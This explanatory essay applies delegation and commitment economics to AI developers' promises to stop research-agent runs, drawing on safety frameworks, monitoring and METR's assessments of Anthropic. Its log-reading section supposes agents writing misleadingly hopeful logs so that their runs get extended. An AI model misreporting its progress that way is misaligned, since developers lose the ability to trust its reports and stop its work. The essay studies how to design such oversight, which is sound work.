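# Can AI developers bind themselves to stop an AI research agent's run?

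## What a stopping rule for a research agent is

A stopping rule is a condition, set before a piece of work begins, under which that work must end. A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, with little human direction. A stopping rule might end an agent's run after a month, after $20,000 of computing, or once the results so far make success look unlikely. The rule can be hard to keep because, when the condition is met, the agent may seem close to a result, rivals may still be working, and the only party able to enforce the rule may be the company that would profit from ignoring it.

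### Research agents inside AI companies

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a project in which a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share closed of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A stopping rule for a project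 like this could cap the hours or the money, or end the work once the score stopped rising.

It is hard to measure how much of a company's research happens this way. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from the research group Epoch AI, an AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. More than 90% of the work was at that level or the one below, where AI "collaborates". Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

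Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks sampled from July's work records and internal messages. One instance of Claude studied how people and AI had carried out each kind of task, and a separate instance assigned the level. Because Claude graded its own share, the exact figure could be well off, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is harder to explain by lenient grading.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received internal data from Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports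 that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI itself was the main reason. METR also warned that the speed-up might hold only for tasks that a computer can grade. It understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training.

People still decide when to stop. At OpenAI, they judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic says its researchers are still better than its models at recognizing dead ends, though its own test suggests that this lead is shrinking. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A judging model, given the outcome of each session, rated the suggestion from Claude Mythos Preview,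 the best model in the test, above the researcher's step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen a good step, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

A developer in late 2026 can still halt its agents whenever it likes, but halting them now means giving up more research. If agents let a company do twice as much research in a month, a month-long halt gives up twice as much.

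### An agent's run, a training run, and a model's use in research

A promise to stop can concern one agent's run, a training run, or the use of a model for AI research, and these are very different things to give up. Stopping one agent's run ends a single project while the rest of the company carries on. Stopping a training run leaves a model unfinished, at whatever ability it had reached. Ending a model's use for AI research leaves the model intact, and perhaps on sale, but takes it away from the company's own researchers. (An agent's run and a training run both count as research runs: continuous pieces of work that someone can extend or halt.)

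Most of developers' public promises are about the training and use of models. Developers usually make these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which AI capabilities require particular safeguards or a halt. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, stated levels of AI ability that trigger duties for the developer. One common threshold concerns help with making biological weapons. Another concerns AI that automates AI research at the level of a human expert, so progress in research agents can itself trigger these duties.

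A framework's halt clause sets out when development or deployment must stop. Meta's, for example, commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot mitigate the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve developers as of December 2025. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Six have both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. Cohere's has neither. The paper groups the frameworks' common elements under nine headings, none of which covers ending a single agent's run.

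Even a halt on deployment might not stop research agents, because a company could withhold a new model from customers and keep using it in its own laboratory, where a model that is good at AI research is most valuable. Whether a given clause forbids this depends on how the developer defines deployment.

The newest proposal also concerns models as a whole. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea but had reservations about using pretraining loss (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These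 limits would not restrict how long a company could let any one agent run.

Existing controls on working agents operate on single actions. Anthropic's live monitoring system, for example, checks what an agent is about to do and blocks or adjusts steps that look dangerous. In August 2026 it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, according to figures reported by IT之家. An agent that took only harmless steps could keep working indefinitely without triggering it.

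The evidence about stopping rules for single runs is therefore indirect, and we can't assume that what holds for the larger cases also holds for them. A developer gives up much less by ending one agent's run than by abandoning a model, which should make the promise easier to keep. But customers and rivals notice when a company cancels a release, whereas hardly anyone outside the company would know that an agent had run for an extra week. A developer with a good record on public pauses might still be lax about private cutoffs, and the reverse is also possible.

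### Delegation and the power to commit

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. Here the developer is the principal and the AI system is the agent. The developer can set a cutoff, which is the level of belief, time or spending at which the stopping rule takes effect. A cutoff on belief, as in the economist Yingni Guo's delegation model, ends the work when the evidence has made success too unlikely. The developer can also set the scope of discretion, which is the range of choices the agent may make without asking before the cutoff. In Anthropic's supervision project the scope was wide, since the agents designed every experiment, but they were not allowed to change the question or the scoring.

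All of this assumes that the principal, here the developer, will do what it said. Commitment power is the ability to make a promise that one will keep even when breaking it would be to one's advantage. Being able to switch off an agent does not give a developer this power. The developer also needs some way to constrain its own later decisions, because the person who wrote the stopping rule may later want an exception to it.

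The classic treatment of this problem is *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). The research it started earned them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics (Money and Banking, *Time Consistency*). One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but that once houses were built, it would be sensible to protect them with costly dams and levees. If everyone believed that the government would never build the dams, nobody would build houses there. But people can work out that the government will protect the houses once they exist. So they build, even if the government sincerely announced that it wouldn't protect them, and the government pays for the dams.

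A plan is time-consistent if its maker still wants to follow it when each later date arrives. The plan to leave the flood plain unprotected is not time-consistent. Kydland and Prescott used a two-period model to show when plans have this problem. People's decisions in the first period depend partly on the policy they expect in the second. By the second period those decisions have been made, so a policymaker who then picks the best available policy ignores how expecting that policy affected them. The policy that was best in advance is generally still best in the second period only if the expected policy does not influence the earlier decisions, or if changes in those decisions do not matter to the policymaker's goal.

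An AI developer's promise to stop may persuade rivals to slow down and governments not to legislate, if they expect the developer to keep it. Once they have acted on the promise, the developer already has that benefit, and continuing may look better than stopping.

The argument doesn't require bad faith or short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker considers the whole future at every step and still gets a worse outcome than a binding rule would have given. A developer could likewise deliberate long and honestly, make only decisions that were defensible at the time, and still break a promise. Better intentions would not solve this problem, which in the flood plain example takes a law against building.

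A stopping rule can allow for new evidence, which matters because a developer that runs past its cutoff may say, perhaps correctly, that it has learned something since. In Kydland and Prescott's framework, a policy can consist of responses to things the policymaker will observe only later, so long as the responses themselves are settled beforehand. A rule to stop after 800 hours unless the score rose by five points in the last hundred hours is therefore still a commitment. But the developer commits to very little if its rule is to stop after 800 hours unless it then sees good reason to go on.

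### Four questions to ask of a promise

Anthropic has set out part of what a believable pause across the industry would need. It would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, according to *When AI builds itself*. For a promise by a single developer, four questions do most of the work:

1. Did the developer fix the trigger in advance?
2. Who decides whether the trigger has occurred?
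3. What does breaking the promise cost?
4. Who can enforce it?

The trigger for stopping a run can be a date, a sum of money, a test score or a judgement. Dates and sums leave little to argue about, but they are poor measures of danger. A condition that requires judgement, such as "until safeguards are adequate", is more closely tied to the danger, but the developer can interpret it loosely enough to carry on as before without technically breaking the promise.

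Who decides matters most when the trigger is a judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If it can be this unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, even after a close look at internal data, a halt may depend more on who makes that judgement than on where the threshold is set.

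For a promise to stop to hold, the developer must lose more by breaking it than it would gain by continuing when the stop is triggered. That gain depends heavily on the kind of trigger. A cutoff on belief ends work that has come to look unpromising, so the developer would gain little by continuing. But a capability threshold is triggered when a model has turned out unusually able, which is also when it is most valuable to its developer. A penalty also deters little if breaches are so hard to detect that it is almost never imposed.

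Enforcement needs somebody who can stop the developer, or penalize it, without its consent. That could be a board, an outside evaluator with real authority, or a court, and each can act only on what it can see. METR had what it called unprecedented access to Anthropic's research and development data. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published, and used it on most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could speed up other AI developers.

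## Guo's delegation model and why its deadline is credible

Some stopping rules need no outside enforcement, because the party that set them still wants to stop when the time comes. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Guo (2016) proved this for a deadline that a principal sets for an agent who knows more about a project and is keener on it. Guo had in mind applications such as in-house innovation and research grants, not AI, but the setting resembles an AI agent's research run because the principal cannot see how promising the agent thinks the project is, does not pay for results, and can only limit what the agent does.

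### How the model works

The agent continually divides a resource, such as working time or computing, between a safe task and a risky one. The safe task has a steady, known payoff. Economists call the risky task a one-armed bandit because, like a slot machine, it has a payout rate that the player does not know. In the simplest version, a good risky task produces successes at random, at an average rate λ, and a bad one never produces any. The successes follow a Poisson process, so the chance of one in the next hour does not depend on how long the agent has already waited.

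A single success then proves that the project is good. Until one comes, the probability p that the project is good falls. If the whole resource goes to the risky task, it falls at the rate λp(1 − p), which is fastest when p is one half.

If both players knew whether the project was good, both would choose the risky task for a good project and the safe task for a bad one. They differ in how much failure they will tolerate before giving up. Guo summarizes each player's stakes with a benefit-cost ratio, η = (λh − s)/s, where h is the value of a success to that player and s is what the safe task would have yielded. The agent's ratio is higher than the principal's, perhaps because a success would help the agent's career, or because the resource costs the principal more. A player deciding alone would continue until p fell to r/(r + (λ + r)η), where r is the rate at which both players discount the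 future. A higher η lowers that level, so from the same starting belief the agent would always stop later than the principal.

The agent also has a private prior, which is the probability it initially gives to the project being good. The principal knows only how common each prior is. Everything after the start is public, so both players see how the agent uses the resource and whether a success has come.

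The principal can't just ask the agent for its prior, because an agent with a low prior would claim a high one to get more time. Guo shows that any policy affects the players' payoffs only through two numbers: how much of the resource it would put into the risky task if the project were good, and how much if it were bad. Each player weights the first number, relative to the second, by the odds that the project is good times η. An agent with a modest prior and a strong taste for success therefore chooses as a principal with a high prior would.

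### The cutoff and the sliding deadline

In the best contract, the principal picks a reference prior, θ*, and tracks what an agent who started with that prior would now believe. While this belief is above a cutoff, the agent may do as it likes, including quit. Once the belief reaches the cutoff, the agent must switch to the safe task. Until a success arrives, the belief falls along a path that the principal can compute on the first day, so the rule amounts to a deadline. Agents with priors below θ* choose to quit before the deadline, and all the others stop when it arrives.

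In a second version of the model, bad projects can also succeed, but less often than good ones, so a success doesn't prove that the project is good. It raises the tracked belief by a limited amount, which postpones the deadline, and then the belief starts to fall again. (In the simpler version, the first success raises the belief to one and the deadline disappears.) Guo's example is Google Wave, a well-publicized and well-funded product that Google cancelled in August 2010 because it had not met the goal set by the company's executives.

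Under this contract, pessimistic agents run for longer than the principal would allow if it knew their priors, and the most optimistic ones stop too soon. A shorter deadline would waste less on poor projects but would end more of the good ones too early.

The proof needs a condition on the distribution of priors. For every prior θ up to θ*, ηA/(ηA − ηP) must be at least (3θ − 1) − θ(1 − θ)f′(θ)/f(θ), where f(θ) is the density of priors and ηA and ηP are the agent's and the principal's ratios. Roughly, the density must not fall too steeply as the prior rises, and the condition is easier to meet when the players' interests are closer. If priors are spread evenly, the condition holds whenever the agent's ratio is at most twice the principal's. Where it fails, a different contract may do better than a deadline.

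### A simplified example

The following example is simpler than Guo's model. The first success ends the project, neither side discounts the future, and the developer can set only a deadline, before which the agent is free to stop. A good project produces a success at a rate of 0.1 a day. Each day costs 1, and both sides count that cost in full. A success is worth 40 to the developer and 100 to the agent. An AI system may have no stake in the usual sense, so the 100 represents how heavily its training has led it to weigh success against spending.

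For the developer, another day is worth running as long as 0.1 × 40 × p is more than 1, so the developer wants to stop when p falls to 0.25. The same calculation gives the agent a threshold of 0.1. Suppose both start from a prior of 0.5, or odds of one to one. After t days without a success, the odds have been multiplied by e^(−0.1t). The developer's stopping point, odds of one to three, comes on day 11, and the agent's, odds of one to nine, comes on day 22.

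Guo's ratio η is 3 for the developer and 9 for the agent, and each side's preferred last day is 10 × ln(odds × η). This gives the following days for two possible priors, and for a developer that knows only that the two are equally likely:

| Agent's prior | Developer would stop on day | Agent would stop on day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (pessimist) | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.8 (optimist) | 24.8 | 35.8 |
| Unknown to the developer, 0.5 or 0.8 | 17.2 | 22.0 or 35.8 |

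A developer that can't tell the two kinds of agent apart uses the average prior, 0.65, and its best single deadline is about day 17.2. Its expected gain from the project across both kinds is about 10.0, after costs.

Suppose that day 17.2 arrives without a success. The optimist still gives the project a 42% chance of being good, the pessimist gives it 15%, and the developer's own estimate is exactly 25%. Both kinds of agent would have reached this day, so the developer learns nothing from seeing the agent still working and doesn't want to extend the deadline. A longer extension to day 24.8, the developer's ideal deadline for an optimist, would reduce the developer's expected gain over the whole project to 9.7, because a pessimist would use the extra time up to day 22.

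### Why the principal still wants to stop

Guo first finds the best contract for a principal who can fully commit, then asks whether the principal would later want to back out. A contract is time-consistent if it remains the principal's best choice after any history that can arise while both sides follow it, given what the principal has learned about the agent by then. The deadline is time-consistent under the same condition that makes it the best contract.

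The reason is easier to see when some agents quit early. If the payoffs stay the same as in the example but the agent's prior is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best deadline becomes day 22. An agent with a prior of 0.2 quits on about day 8, which reveals that its prior was low. The developer realizes that it would never have started the project had it known this, but the eight days are already gone, so it can only agree to stop.

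While the agent continues, the developer learns that the agent's prior cannot have been very low, which offsets some of the bad news from the lack of success. Before day 22, the average prior among agents that would still be running is high enough for the developer to want them to continue. By day 22, every agent with a prior below 0.5 has quit. The remaining priors average 0.75, and a developer with a prior of 0.75 would stop that day. By the developer's standard, agents with priors below 0.75 have then run too long or should not have started, and those with priors above 0.75 have not run long enough. The developer cannot tell which kind of agent it has, so it has no basis for making an exception.

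Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, trace the result to the fact that time runs only forwards. In their illustration, put into days, the principal's best day to stop is equally likely to be any of the next hundred. Only the agent knows which, and it would like to stop ten days later. If the agent calls a halt on day 50, the principal learns that day 40 would have been best, but that day has passed, so its best choice is to stop at once, as the agent wanted. If the agent is still silent on day 90, the principal knows only that the best day lies between 80 and 100, and it stops that day without needing to have promised to.

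The argument fails if the agent is biased towards stopping early instead. Suppose it wants to stop ten days too soon. When it calls a halt on day 50, the principal learns that the best day is day 60 and can still wait until then. An agent that expects this no longer has reason to be candid. As Hörner and Skrzypacz note, Guo also finds that the best contract is not time-consistent when the agent is biased towards early action.

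A developer can therefore set a deadline and expect to keep it if training has made the research agent persistent. But if the agent tends to declare a task finished too soon, the developer's promise to stop when the agent recommends it is much weaker, because the developer will often have good reason to continue.

The proof gives no reason to think that a developer would also want to stop at a capability threshold. It assumes that the players' stakes are fixed from the start, even for an unpromising project.

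### What the developer learns from the agent's logs

Guo's principal sees the spending and the successes but not the prior. A developer can usually see much more, including the agent's notes, its code, its failed experiments and whatever reasoning it writes down. In the example with two priors, a developer that reads the logs and learns which prior the agent holds will want to stop a pessimist on day 11 and let an optimist run until about day 24.8. If it first reads the logs on day 17.2, it can't recover the six days a pessimist has wasted, but it will want to give an optimist almost eight more days.

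If the logs were always reliable, reading them would raise the developer's expected payoff from 10.0 to 10.8. But a pessimistic agent gets only 11 days if the developer recognizes it, and the 22 days it wants if it passes for an optimist. Every agent therefore has a reason to look optimistic. If they all do and the developer believes the logs, its payoff falls to 9.7, below the 10.0 it would get without reading them. If the developer stops believing the logs, it goes back to setting a single deadline on day 17.2.

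Whether this happens in practice depends partly on whether a log shows how promising the project is. A log records what the agent wrote and ran, which may not include the estimate that guides its choices. The log may also be too long for anyone to read, in which case the agent's information stays private even though the developer has the full log. This is less of an obstacle if an AI can read the log. In Anthropic's test, Claude suggested a better next step from the record of a research session, and a model that can do this could perhaps also estimate how promising an agent's project looks.

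The problem can arise even if the agent isn't scheming. Suppose a developer extends runs whose logs sound hopeful, the longer runs succeed more often, and the developer trains later agents on the successful runs. Those agents will tend to write hopeful logs whatever the project's prospects. The people supervising a run may also add bias, because they want it to succeed and can choose which parts of the log to show whoever sets the deadline.

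Unlike Guo's principal, a developer can check for pessimists posing as optimists by starting many similar runs and recording how many succeed. In the example, 73% of true optimists succeed by day 24.8. If every pessimist poses as an optimist, the success rate among optimistic-looking runs drops to 59%, and a developer would probably notice that over a hundred runs. It could also ask a separate copy of the agent, which has no run to prolong, to estimate the project's chances from the same material. Neither check would help much with an unusual project, because there is no record to compare with and the copy may share the original's errors.

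The other remedy is for the developer to avoid learning the agent's prior. In *Delegation and Dynamic Incentives*, Shin and Strausz modelled a principal with limited power to commit and found that delegating can improve incentives by creating information that the principal lacks. This avoids a ratchet effect, in which an agent hides how well it can perform because a principal who found out would demand more. Similarly, a developer that knows nothing about the agent's prior has no grounds for extending one run and not another.

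A developer has to read the logs to catch dangerous actions, but it could have one team read them for danger and another team, which sees only successes and spending, apply the deadline. Keeping the teams separate is also a promise, and the developer would be tempted to break it when someone on the first team mentions that a run looks close to a result.

### Contracts that need more commitment

Commitment matters more when a contract works by threatening an outcome that neither side will want when the time comes. The example can be turned into such a case. Suppose that the developer can also oblige an agent to keep working, and that it offers a choice between stopping on day 15 and running until day 32, unless a success comes first. A pessimist narrowly prefers day 15, because day 32 would commit it to ten days of work that it no longer thinks worthwhile. An optimist prefers day 32. The developer's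 expected payoff is about 10.4, which beats the 10.0 from a single deadline. (Guo's condition is for priors spread over a range, so it doesn't guarantee that a deadline is best when there are only two.)

The agent's choice reveals its prior, and the developer would then rather stop the pessimist on day 11 and the optimist on day 24.8. An agent that foresaw this would always claim to be an optimist, and the contract would fail. The better contract therefore works only if the developer can bind itself, whereas any developer can use the single deadline as long as it doesn't learn the prior.

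McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, found a similar divide in a model of drug approval. A company runs costly trials and can give up at any time, and a regulator decides how much evidence it requires. If neither side has private information, the regulator's best rule starts with a fixed standard. Whenever the results get so bad that the company would otherwise quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company going, and never raises it again. McClellan shows that the same outcome can arise in equilibrium without any commitment, even though the regulator might be expected to go back on this rule once the results improved. A 2017 version of the paper adds that the arrangement stays efficient after every history, so no change would ever benefit one side without hurting the other.

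This changes when the company knows something about its drug that the regulator does not. The best contract may then include a fast track that optimistic companies can choose. The standard starts lower but jumps if the results disappoint. The jump hurts both the regulator and the company, but it is meant to keep pessimistic companies off the fast track, since they think disappointing results more likely. If this works, every company that faces the jump was truly optimistic when it chose the fast track, and the regulator would gain by sparing it. McClellan concludes that this contract does require commitment, and thinks the US drug regulator could commit because it has so many later drugs to consider.

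Unlike the company in McClellan's model, a research agent normally can't quit. Guo's model fits research runs better in this respect, because the principal controls the work throughout and never has to soften the rule to keep the agent from quitting.

The principal still needs commitment even when it can pay the agent. In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016), the principal can offer bonuses and penalties, but it cannot see whether the agent is working or how able it is. The paper assumes full commitment from the start. In the best pair of contracts, a high-ability agent works for the efficient length of time, while a low-ability agent typically has to stop too early. The early stop makes the low-ability contract less attractive to high-ability agents, who would otherwise profit by taking it. If the principal could observe either effort or ability, it would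 have no reason to distort the stopping time. When the early stop arrives, however, the project is still worth continuing, and both sides could gain by agreeing to go on. If high-ability agents expected such an extension, the early stop would no longer deter them from taking the low-ability contract.

Commitment matters most in *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021). The agent wants to invest in a project immediately, while the principal wants to wait for good news, which only the agent can see. If a report of good news led to immediate investment, the agent would report good news on the first day, whether or not it was true. So the principal commits to a delay after each report, and makes the delay shorter the later the report comes. If investment comes five days after a report made today, but four and a half days after a report made tomorrow, then waiting another day for real information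 delays investment by only half a day.

As Escobar and Zhang point out, this means holding back an investment that both sides know to be good, which never happens in Guo's model, where successes are public. After a truthful report, each further day of delay hurts both the principal and the agent. A principal without commitment would therefore invest at once, which would make the agent's reports useless.

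A developer faces a version of this problem when an agent reports that a new training method works and the developer must decide whether to use it for its next model. A fixed waiting period would discourage premature claims, but the developer would be tempted to cut it short each time a claim looked convincing. Access to the logs weakens the deadline in Guo's setting, but it helps here because a developer that can check the claimed result itself doesn't need the delay.

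## How renegotiation undoes a promised stop

A developer that cuts a waiting period short because a claim looks convincing has renegotiated its own rule. Economists call a contract renegotiation-proof if the parties would never later jointly prefer to replace it. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) point out in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* that contracts that fail this test rarely last, because courts usually let two parties rewrite an agreement that both want to change. A promise to stop a research run is even easier to undo, because the developer needs nobody's consent.

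### Why the freedom to renegotiate does harm

Being able to renegotiate a contract can hurt the people who signed it. Dewatripont and Maskin start from a contract that covers every eventuality. The parties can write into it any later change that would make them better off, as judged on the day they sign. The freedom to renegotiate therefore adds nothing useful, and it rules out contracts that work only because everyone expects them to stand.

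One example is a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday the pupils have studied, the test has served its purpose, and everybody would be happy to cancel it. Pupils who expect it to be cancelled don't study. Here the parties' aims change because nobody can undo Monday's studying. Aims can also change when somebody learns something, which happens constantly in research.

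Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, studied how learning affects a seller and a buyer who deal with each other repeatedly. Only the buyer knows how much the good is worth to it. The seller wants to hold out for a high price, but a buyer that refuses to pay reveals that it probably values the good less. Both sides would then gain from a lower price, so a buyer that expects the price to fall has a reason to wait. Hart and Tirole found that if the parties can renegotiate, the best long-term contract closely resembles what happens when a seller of durable goods cannot commit to future prices.

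Dewatripont (1989) found a similar problem in labour contracts, where information revealed while a contract runs gives both sides reason to change its terms. The same objection applies to the early stop that Halac and colleagues prescribe for low-ability agents.

Like any real contract, a stopping rule written today can't cover everything that might happen in AI over the next year, which is a fair argument for letting the developer amend it. Some amendments will be sensible responses to events that nobody foresaw. But the same freedom lets the developer make amendments that it had every reason to foresee.

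### A developer that revises alone

In an ordinary contract, each party can refuse a change that would hurt it. But an AI agent cannot refuse a new deadline, and the members of the public who might bear the risks of a longer run are not parties to the agreement. The developer therefore changes the rule whenever that suits it. For such a promise, renegotiation-proofness reduces to time consistency, meaning that the promise holds only if the developer still wants to keep it.

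In a simplified example based on Guo's model, if both sides start with a prior of 0.5, the developer wants to stop on day 11 and the agent on day 22. If neither can pay the other, a contract to stop on any fixed day from 11 to 22 is renegotiation-proof, because an earlier date would hurt the agent and a later one would hurt the developer. If the agent has no say in renegotiation, only a contract to stop on day 11 is renegotiation-proof.

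Removing the agent's veto does no harm in this case, since it only lets the developer stop sooner. Problems arise when the developer wants to run the agent for longer than promised, which can happen in at least three ways.

### A rival's advance

Suppose the developer has promised to stop on day 11, when the chance that the project is good will have fallen to 25%. That morning a rival releases a strong new model. The developer now values a success at 70 instead of 40, because without one it expects to lose customers. A good project still succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a day, so another day of work is worth 0.1 × 70 × 0.25 = 1.75 and costs 1.

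The developer now wants to continue until the chance that the project is good falls to one in seven, which happens on day 17.9. The extra week has a 12.5% chance of producing a success worth 70, and its expected cost is about 6.45, so the developer gains about 2.3 by breaking the promise.

A cutoff on belief is set at the point where the developer is indifferent between stopping and continuing, so any rise in the value of a success makes it want to continue, even if the project looks no more promising than it did the day before. A rise from 40 to 42 would add about 15 hours. If a second rival then raised the value to 100, the new deadline would move from day 18 to day 22. Guo's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes the players' stakes are fixed.

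The developer could write the exception into the rule by promising to stop on day 11, or on day 18 if a rival's advance raises the value of a success to 70. It would keep that promise, and for its own planning the rule is better than a fixed date. But the promise is much less useful to outsiders who hoped it would slow a race, because the limit loosens whenever the race speeds up. The developer would also be the one to judge how much a rival's advance had raised the stakes.

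Rivals can also make the developer more willing to stop. If a rival had already solved the problem and published the answer, a success might be worth less than 40, and the developer would be glad to stop.

### Money already spent

Suppose a training run costs 16 in total and will return 9. A developer that knew this at the start would not begin, because the run loses 7. But the developer learns it only after spending 10. Finishing then costs another 6 and brings in 9, which reduces the developer's total loss from 10 to 7.

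The developer is right to ignore the 10 it has already spent, which is why its earlier threat to cancel an unprofitable run was never believable. It is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy, which would mean continuing because of what it had already spent.

The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a funding limit that the funder extends because, once money is sunk, continuing pays more than stopping. He was describing socialist enterprises, which knew that the state would cover their losses. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) later also applied the idea to market economies and compared it with other commitment problems.

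Dewatripont and Maskin showed in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995) that a bank interested only in profit would also carry out such rescues. Many economists had attributed them to politics, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. In the paper's model, an entrepreneur asks the bank for one unit of capital. A good project pays off after one period, while a poor one pays nothing until it has received a second unit. The bank can't tell the two apart until it has made the first loan.

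In the case of interest, an entrepreneur with a poor project loses if the bank cancels it after it starts, but benefits personally if it is completed. A believable threat to cancel would therefore keep poor projects from starting. But once the first unit is spent, the bank makes the second loan whenever it expects to get back more than one unit. Entrepreneurs with poor projects know this, so they apply for loans anyway.

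Inside an AI company, the team that proposes a project plays the entrepreneur's role. If management always completes half-finished projects, the team has less reason to be honest about how long the work will take.

In the training-run example, the threat to cancel is believable only while the remaining cost is more than 9, which means before the developer has spent 7 of the 16. After that point, the developer will let the run finish unless a review reveals something that lowers the expected return. This is a problem for safety frameworks, because tests may not detect dangerous abilities until late in a run, when stopping saves little money.

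Dewatripont and Maskin propose dividing the capital between two banks, so that the first must persuade the second to pay for completion. In their model, a poor project returns R with probability a, and the first bank can raise a by monitoring the project at a cost ψ(a). A bank that funded the whole project would monitor until the marginal cost ψ′(a) equalled R. The second bank can't observe the monitoring, and it demands a payment of 1/a if the project succeeds, to cover its unit of capital. The first bank then keeps only R − 1/a, so it monitors less and the project is worth less. If the expected return falls below the one unit needed to finish, nobody finishes the project.

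In the training-run example, the return would have to fall from 9 to below 6, the cost of continuing, for the promised stop to hold. A developer with large cash reserves resembles the single bank. A developer that must raise new money halfway through is closer to the divided arrangement, but only if the new investors know less than the old ones or trust the developer less. A well-informed investor would pay 6 for a return of 9.

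Dividing the money also discourages slow projects that would have been very profitable, because they too need a second loan. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest this could help explain why companies in Britain and America seemed more preoccupied with short-term returns than those in Germany and Japan.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

A promise can also fail without any news or sunk cost. Suppose each day of work on the earlier project, where a success is worth 40, also does 0.5 of expected harm to people outside the company, perhaps because the agent might damage systems they use. A day then costs society 1.5, so it is worth running only while 0.1 × 40 × p is more than 1.5, where p is the chance that the project is good. That chance falls to the break-even level of 37.5% on day 5.1.

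The developer has wanted to stop on day 11 from the start. If it promised to stop on day 5, perhaps to avoid regulation, it would want to break the promise as soon as day 5 arrived. By running on to day 11, it would gain about 1.3 and outsiders would lose about 2.7.

This assumes that a success is worth 40 to everyone combined. If outsiders also benefited, say from a better method for supervising AI, and this raised the total to 60, the best day for society to stop would again be day 11. Outsiders do not always want an earlier stop than the developer does. When they do, a sincere and well-informed developer that counts only its own costs will still let the run go on too long.

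Charging the developer 0.5 a day would solve this problem in the example. The developer would then choose to stop on day 5 itself and have no reason to change its mind later. Somebody else would have to measure the harm and impose the charge, and a small chance of a disaster is much harder to measure than a known amount of harm each day.

### Pledges to a third party

A developer that doesn't trust its future self could promise to pay a third party if it breaks the rule. Suppose it pledges 10 to an outside organization if it runs past day 11. When the rival's advance arrives, continuing is worth 2.3 to the developer, so the pledge looks more than large enough to make it stop.

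But the developer can offer the organization a payment of 1 to waive the pledge. If the organization refuses, the developer stops and the organization gets nothing, so it is better off accepting. Raising the pledge to 1,000 would not change this. Dewatripont and Maskin make this objection in their 1990 paper and conclude that such a scheme needs an outsider who cannot be bribed. They suggest that a market might develop for third parties known for their integrity.

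A promised stop is also more likely to survive renegotiation if the outsider holding the pledge would be harmed by a longer run. Extending the run from day 5 to day 11 gains the developer 1.3 and loses outsiders 2.7, so if those outsiders held the pledge, the developer could not afford to buy their consent. If a success were worth 70, the developer could afford to compensate them and run until about day 13, which could leave everyone better off. In practice, there may be millions of people at risk, and they may not know about the run. Somebody would have to hold the pledge on their behalf, and that person might accept a payment smaller than the harm.

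Contracts meant to influence a competitor have the same weakness. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. The contract might, for example, promise high severance pay. That would make layoffs expensive, so the competitor should expect the firm to keep producing a lot even if the competitor enters, leaving it little profit. But once the competitor has entered, the firm and its workers can both gain by cancelling the severance pay, cutting output and sharing the savings.

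Dewatripont found that the firm's contract with its workers does nothing to deter rivals from entering the market if both sides have the same information. The contract keeps some force if one side knows something the other does not, because it is then harder for them to agree on a change. Fulghieri and Nagarajan note in *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (1992) that the parties to a contract can quickly undo it by agreement, whereas a physical investment such as a factory stays in place.

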